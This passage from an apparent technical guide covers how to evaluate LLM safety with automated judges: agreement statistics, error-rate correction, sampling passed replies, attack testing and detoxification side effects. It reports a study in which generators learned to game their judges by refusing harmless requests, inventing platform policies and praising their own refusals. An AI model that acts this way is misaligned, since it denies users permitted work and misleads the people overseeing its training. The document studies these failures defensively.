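An outside judge trained on the same data as the scorer may have learned the same flaws. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (2026) examines guard models that treat refusal phrases as a sign of safety. In WildGuardMix, replies to harmful prompts that contain such phrases are almost always labeled harmless, so a guard model can learn to rely on the phrase instead of checking the content. A guard model trained on another dataset, Aegis2, did this much less. If the scorer and the judge were both trained on WildGuardMix, both could pass a harmful answer that includes an apology.

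The judge also has to apply the developer's rules. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* reports an F1 score of 17.7 for WildGuard on Chinese replies about politically sensitive topics, compared with 90.4 for the largest Qwen guard model. WildGuard scores 83.2 on another Chinese test, so the low score probably reflects different rules more than poor Chinese. For requests where the right answer depends on the details, Yao and colleagues gave their outside judge a reference reply to compare with, which helped it identify needless refusals.

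Even a well-chosen judge can fail. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, trained small judges to copy the scores of a large one, gpt-oss-120b, and then trained generators against the small judges. When the small judges gave a score immediately, the generators gamed them in the usual way, and the small judges' scores approached the maximum while the large judge's fell. When the small judges reasoned first, both scores rose, so a developer who looked only at the scores would have called the training a success.

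The researchers then read roughly 100 replies and found one strategy throughout. Asked for an essay on the habits of successful people, for example, a trained Llama-3.1-8B refused, citing a platform policy against writing essays, then invented the policy's text and added a note approving its own refusal. GPT-4.1, which wasn't used in the training, still chose this Llama model's replies over Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time on a public test of creative writing. Rewriting the large judge's instructions to warn against the strategy didn't help.

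Two other generators scored lower on the public test. The study was about general quality rather than safety, but a safety judge is even less likely to penalize a needless refusal. Reading 100 replies revealed a problem that two strong judges had missed.

### How far safety judges agree

Most comparisons from 2026 show fair to good agreement between language-model judges and people. In *Single Canonical Prompts Underestimate LLM Safety's Surface-Form Sensitivity* (2026), a person labelled 185 replies without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the two agreed with a Cohen's kappa of 0.86. *Chain of Risk* (2026) reports 0.74 for final replies in a small sample, which is at least as high as the agreement among its human raters. In *IndicSafe* (2026), which covers South Asian languages, GPT-4o reached 0.64 on 3,000 replies, and many of the disagreements were over borderline cases.

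Replies are harder to judge than requests. In *BabelSafe* (2026), a language model labelled requests and replies, and ten people checked each label in a sample. Their individual verdicts agreed with the model's labels 88.1% of the time for plain requests but only 72.6% of the time for replies.

Judges also disagree with each other. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) finds that any two of its language-model annotators gave conflicting labels to 10–20% of a public safety dataset. The three guard models combined in *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026) disagreed so often that its developers replaced the two-way label with five levels. Agreement also varies widely by subject. For the six judges compared by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, Krippendorff's alpha for safety was 0.60 on English replies about violence and similar harms. On regulated advice and automated decisions it was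 −0.04, slightly worse than chance, although the judges gave matching verdicts 74% of the time.

Attacks make judging even harder. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports 6,642 human labels for replies that four open models gave to harmful requests, mostly while under attack. One automatic judge had flagged all these replies as harmful, but people considered only 1,437 (22%) harmful. On a balanced subset, four other safety judges did little better than chance. The sample excludes everything the first judge passed, so it measures false alarms well but provides little evidence about missed harm.

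*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) compared an automatic grader's labels with one person's on 618 replies, most of which were difficult for the grader to classify. The grader caught only 69% of the replies that the person considered successful attacks, and 85% of its flags were correct. A developer therefore can't assume that an automatic grader will overcount successful attacks rather than undercount them.

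Safety judges also tend to make the same mistakes. In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, one judge was right on 54% of all replies but on only 17% of the replies that every other judge got wrong. On some kinds of request, almost all the judges agreed and were usually wrong.

None of the agreement figures above shows whether a judge's accuracy changes after a generator is trained against a scorer. The experiment by Liu and colleagues suggests that it can fall sharply, so a developer should measure it again on the trained generator's replies.

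### Correcting the measured rate

Two numbers describe a judge's errors. Sensitivity is the share of unsafe replies that it flags, and specificity is the share of safe replies that it passes. The judge flags some replies correctly and others by mistake, so

measured rate = sensitivity · true rate + (1 − specificity) · (1 − true rate)

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) solves this for the true rate:

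true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The result is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, which dates from 1978 and has long been in use in epidemiology.

Suppose a judge flags 3% of the trained generator's replies, and its specificity is 0.99. If its sensitivity is 0.80, the true unsafe rate is 0.02 / 0.79, or 2.5%. If training has pushed its sensitivity down to 0.30, the true rate is 0.02 / 0.29, or 6.9%. For 10,000 replies, the two cases look like this:

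| | Sensitivity 0.80 | Sensitivity 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe replies | 253 | 690 |
| Unsafe replies flagged | 203 | 207 |
| Safe replies flagged | 97 | 93 |
| Total flagged | 300 | 300 |
| Unsafe replies missed | 50 | 483 |

The judge's report is the same in both cases. Only the passed replies differ.

If the same judge flagged 20% of the original generator's replies with a sensitivity of 0.80, the original unsafe rate was 24%. Reusing that sensitivity after training would suggest that the unsafe rate fell by nine-tenths, when it may have fallen by only about seven-tenths. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, warns against such reuse. The study used exam questions rather than safety tests. On biology questions, one judge's sensitivity + specificity − 1 was 0.38 for one model's answers and only 0.09 for another's. The formula divides by this value, so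 when it is small, a slight error in the inputs becomes a large error in the result. Applying one model's values to another can even reverse which of the two appears better.

### Labelling what the judge passed

To estimate sensitivity again, people have to label replies that the judge passed as well as those it flagged. In the example, they could label all 300 flagged replies and a random 500 of the 9,700 passed ones, without seeing the judge's verdicts. They should find about three unsafe replies among the 500 passed replies if sensitivity is still 0.80, and about 25 if it has fallen to 0.30.

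Suppose they find 25 unsafe replies, which is 5% of the sample. This implies about 485 unsafe replies among all those the judge passed. Adding the 207 unsafe replies among those it flagged gives a total of 692, so the judge's sensitivity is 207 / 692, or 0.30. The labels also give a direct estimate of the true rate, 6.9%, with a margin of error of about two percentage points. The developer can then use the formula for further tests of the same generator on similar prompts.

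Even if none of the 500 replies were unsafe, up to about 0.6% of the passed replies could still be. Labelling the replies that seem riskiest finds unsafe ones more efficiently, but it can bias the estimate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) avoids this bias by weighting each label by one divided by the probability of choosing that item, so a reply with a 10% chance of selection counts as ten.

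*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) criticises the common practice of reporting a judge's results without confidence intervals. These intervals should account for uncertainty in both the human-labelled sample and the test itself.

The formula becomes unreliable when the measured rate is close to the false-alarm rate. With a specificity of 0.99, a measured rate of 1% gives an estimated true rate of zero, and anything lower gives a negative number. A measured rate of zero is also unreliable if the judge misses many faults. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge that caught only about a fifth of the kinds of fault in customer-transaction agents. The judge reported no faults in one set of conversations, but that result doesn't limit how high the true rate could be unless people also check some of the conversations.

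### Harmless prompts and attacks

A developer can't interpret a drop in unsafe replies without knowing how much of it comes from refusals. XSTest and OR-Bench are public collections of harmless prompts that look suspicious. Testing on only one isn't enough, because results can differ widely between them. Jiang and colleagues tested scorers on both, using artificial replies made by placing "Sure." before each prompt. One guard model, OSS-Safeguard-20B, had an F1 score of 91.8 on XSTest but 46.9 on OR-Bench. A moderate increase in refusals could also go unnoticed if there are too few prompts. With 210 harmless prompts, as in the Qwen experiment, a refusal rate of 5% has a margin of error of about three percentage points.

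For the adversarial check, the developer needs attacks that the generator did not see in training. Plain requests and single messages are too easy, as the results for DeepSeek-R1 and Self-RedTeam showed. If the product serves several languages, the developer needs to test each one separately and have people check the judge in each. National AI safety institutes did this for ten languages in *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026).

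The judge also needs to be tested under attack. *TRACE* (2026) compares 18 guard models. PolyGuard-8B, one of the better ones, missed 9.6% of unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged 9.1% of safe ones. Under one type of attack, its F1 score for final replies fell to 29.9. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) recommends choosing guard models by their results on unpublished attacks, because good scores on public tests may not carry over to them.

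Repeated attempts can make an attack look more successful than it is, because the judge's false alarms accumulate. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe replies and an attacker tries each request 100 times, it will flag at least one reply for about 63% of requests even if the generator never fails. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack that relied on many attempts looked the most effective but ranked last after correction for false alarms. A person should therefore check flagged replies before the developer counts an attack as successful.

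### What detoxification did in 2021

General ability can suffer in ways that ratings of single replies don't show. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind gave an early demonstration in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021). They tried to make a language model with 1.4 billion weights less toxic, measuring toxicity with Perspective API, an automatic scorer trained on online comments.

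The study tested three methods. The first removed toxic documents from the training data, and its strictest version kept only 22% of the documents. The second filtered the output by sampling up to four continuations of a prompt and stopping when a separate classifier accepted one. The third was PPLM, the token-guidance method described earlier. Combining all three brought the automatic scores close to zero on ordinary prompts.

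People then rated 300 continuations for each version of the model, with at least three raters for each continuation. Average human ratings of toxicity fell along with the automatic scores, so the improvement was real. But after the strongest interventions, most of the continuations that Perspective still scored as very toxic were false alarms, according to the raters.

Some of this would happen with any imperfect classifier, because a larger share of its flags are wrong when toxic text is rarer. With a sensitivity of 0.80 and a specificity of 0.99, 95% of flags are correct when 20% of texts are toxic, but only 45% are correct when 1% are. But Perspective's errors also had a pattern. Of the texts it flagged from the model with the strictest data filter, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Lowering the toxicity score further would have removed harmless text about gay people along with any remaining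 toxic text.

The strictest data filter also damaged the model's general ability. The model predicted ordinary text about as well as an unfiltered model less than a third of its size, and its accuracy on LAMBADA, a word-prediction test, fell from 50.1% to 34.9%. Raters still found its writing almost as grammatical, comprehensible and consistent as without the filter.

The damage was uneven across groups. The original model predicted text about male and female actors equally well, but the filtered models did worse on text about women. Among the ethnic categories, the original model predicted text about Hispanic Americans best, and filtering worsened predictions of that text the most. Predictions also worsened more for African American English than for white speakers' English, consistent with *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*.

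This kind of damage can barely affect prediction loss. Welbl and colleagues prove that an output filter that accepts at least a share ε of texts raises the loss per token by at most −(log ε)/n, where n is the length of the text. For a filter that accepts a quarter of all 100-token texts, the limit is 0.014, even if it rejects every text that mentions a female actor. A developer should also ask the model to write about different groups and count how often it refuses or the filter rejects its output.

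### Switching off the filter

The same study included the comparison that was missing for LaMDA. The table gives the chance that Perspective rated at least one of 25 continuations of a toxic prompt as toxic.

| Training data | Output filter off | Output filter on |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 87% | 31% |
| Strictest filtering | 41% | 8% |

Testing only the finished system would give 8%, but the same model without its filter scored 41%. The output filter alone had a larger effect than the change in training data alone. Testing both generators with and without the filter takes little extra work when all three already exist.

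### Warning signs

Several results have both a harmless and a worrying explanation, and a further test can usually separate them.

| Warning sign | Likely causes | Test that tells them apart |
|---|---|---|
| The training score rises while an outside judge's score falls | Gaming, or judges with different rules | People apply the written policy to replies on which the two disagree |
| Both scores are nearly perfect | Real improvement, or a shared blind spot | People label a random sample of passed replies |
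| Unsafe replies fall and refusals rise | Better refusals, or over-refusal | Count refusals separately for harmful prompts and for harmless ones that resemble them |
| People consider most flagged replies harmless | Few unsafe replies remain, or the judge penalises a topic or dialect | Compare the share of safe replies flagged in each topic and dialect |
| Plain requests are safe but attacks succeed | Too little variety in the training prompts, or a scorer that misses disguised harm | Run the training scorer on failures that people have confirmed |
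| The product is safe but the downloaded model is not | The filter does most of the work, or the download has different weights or settings | Run the product's own generator with the filter off |
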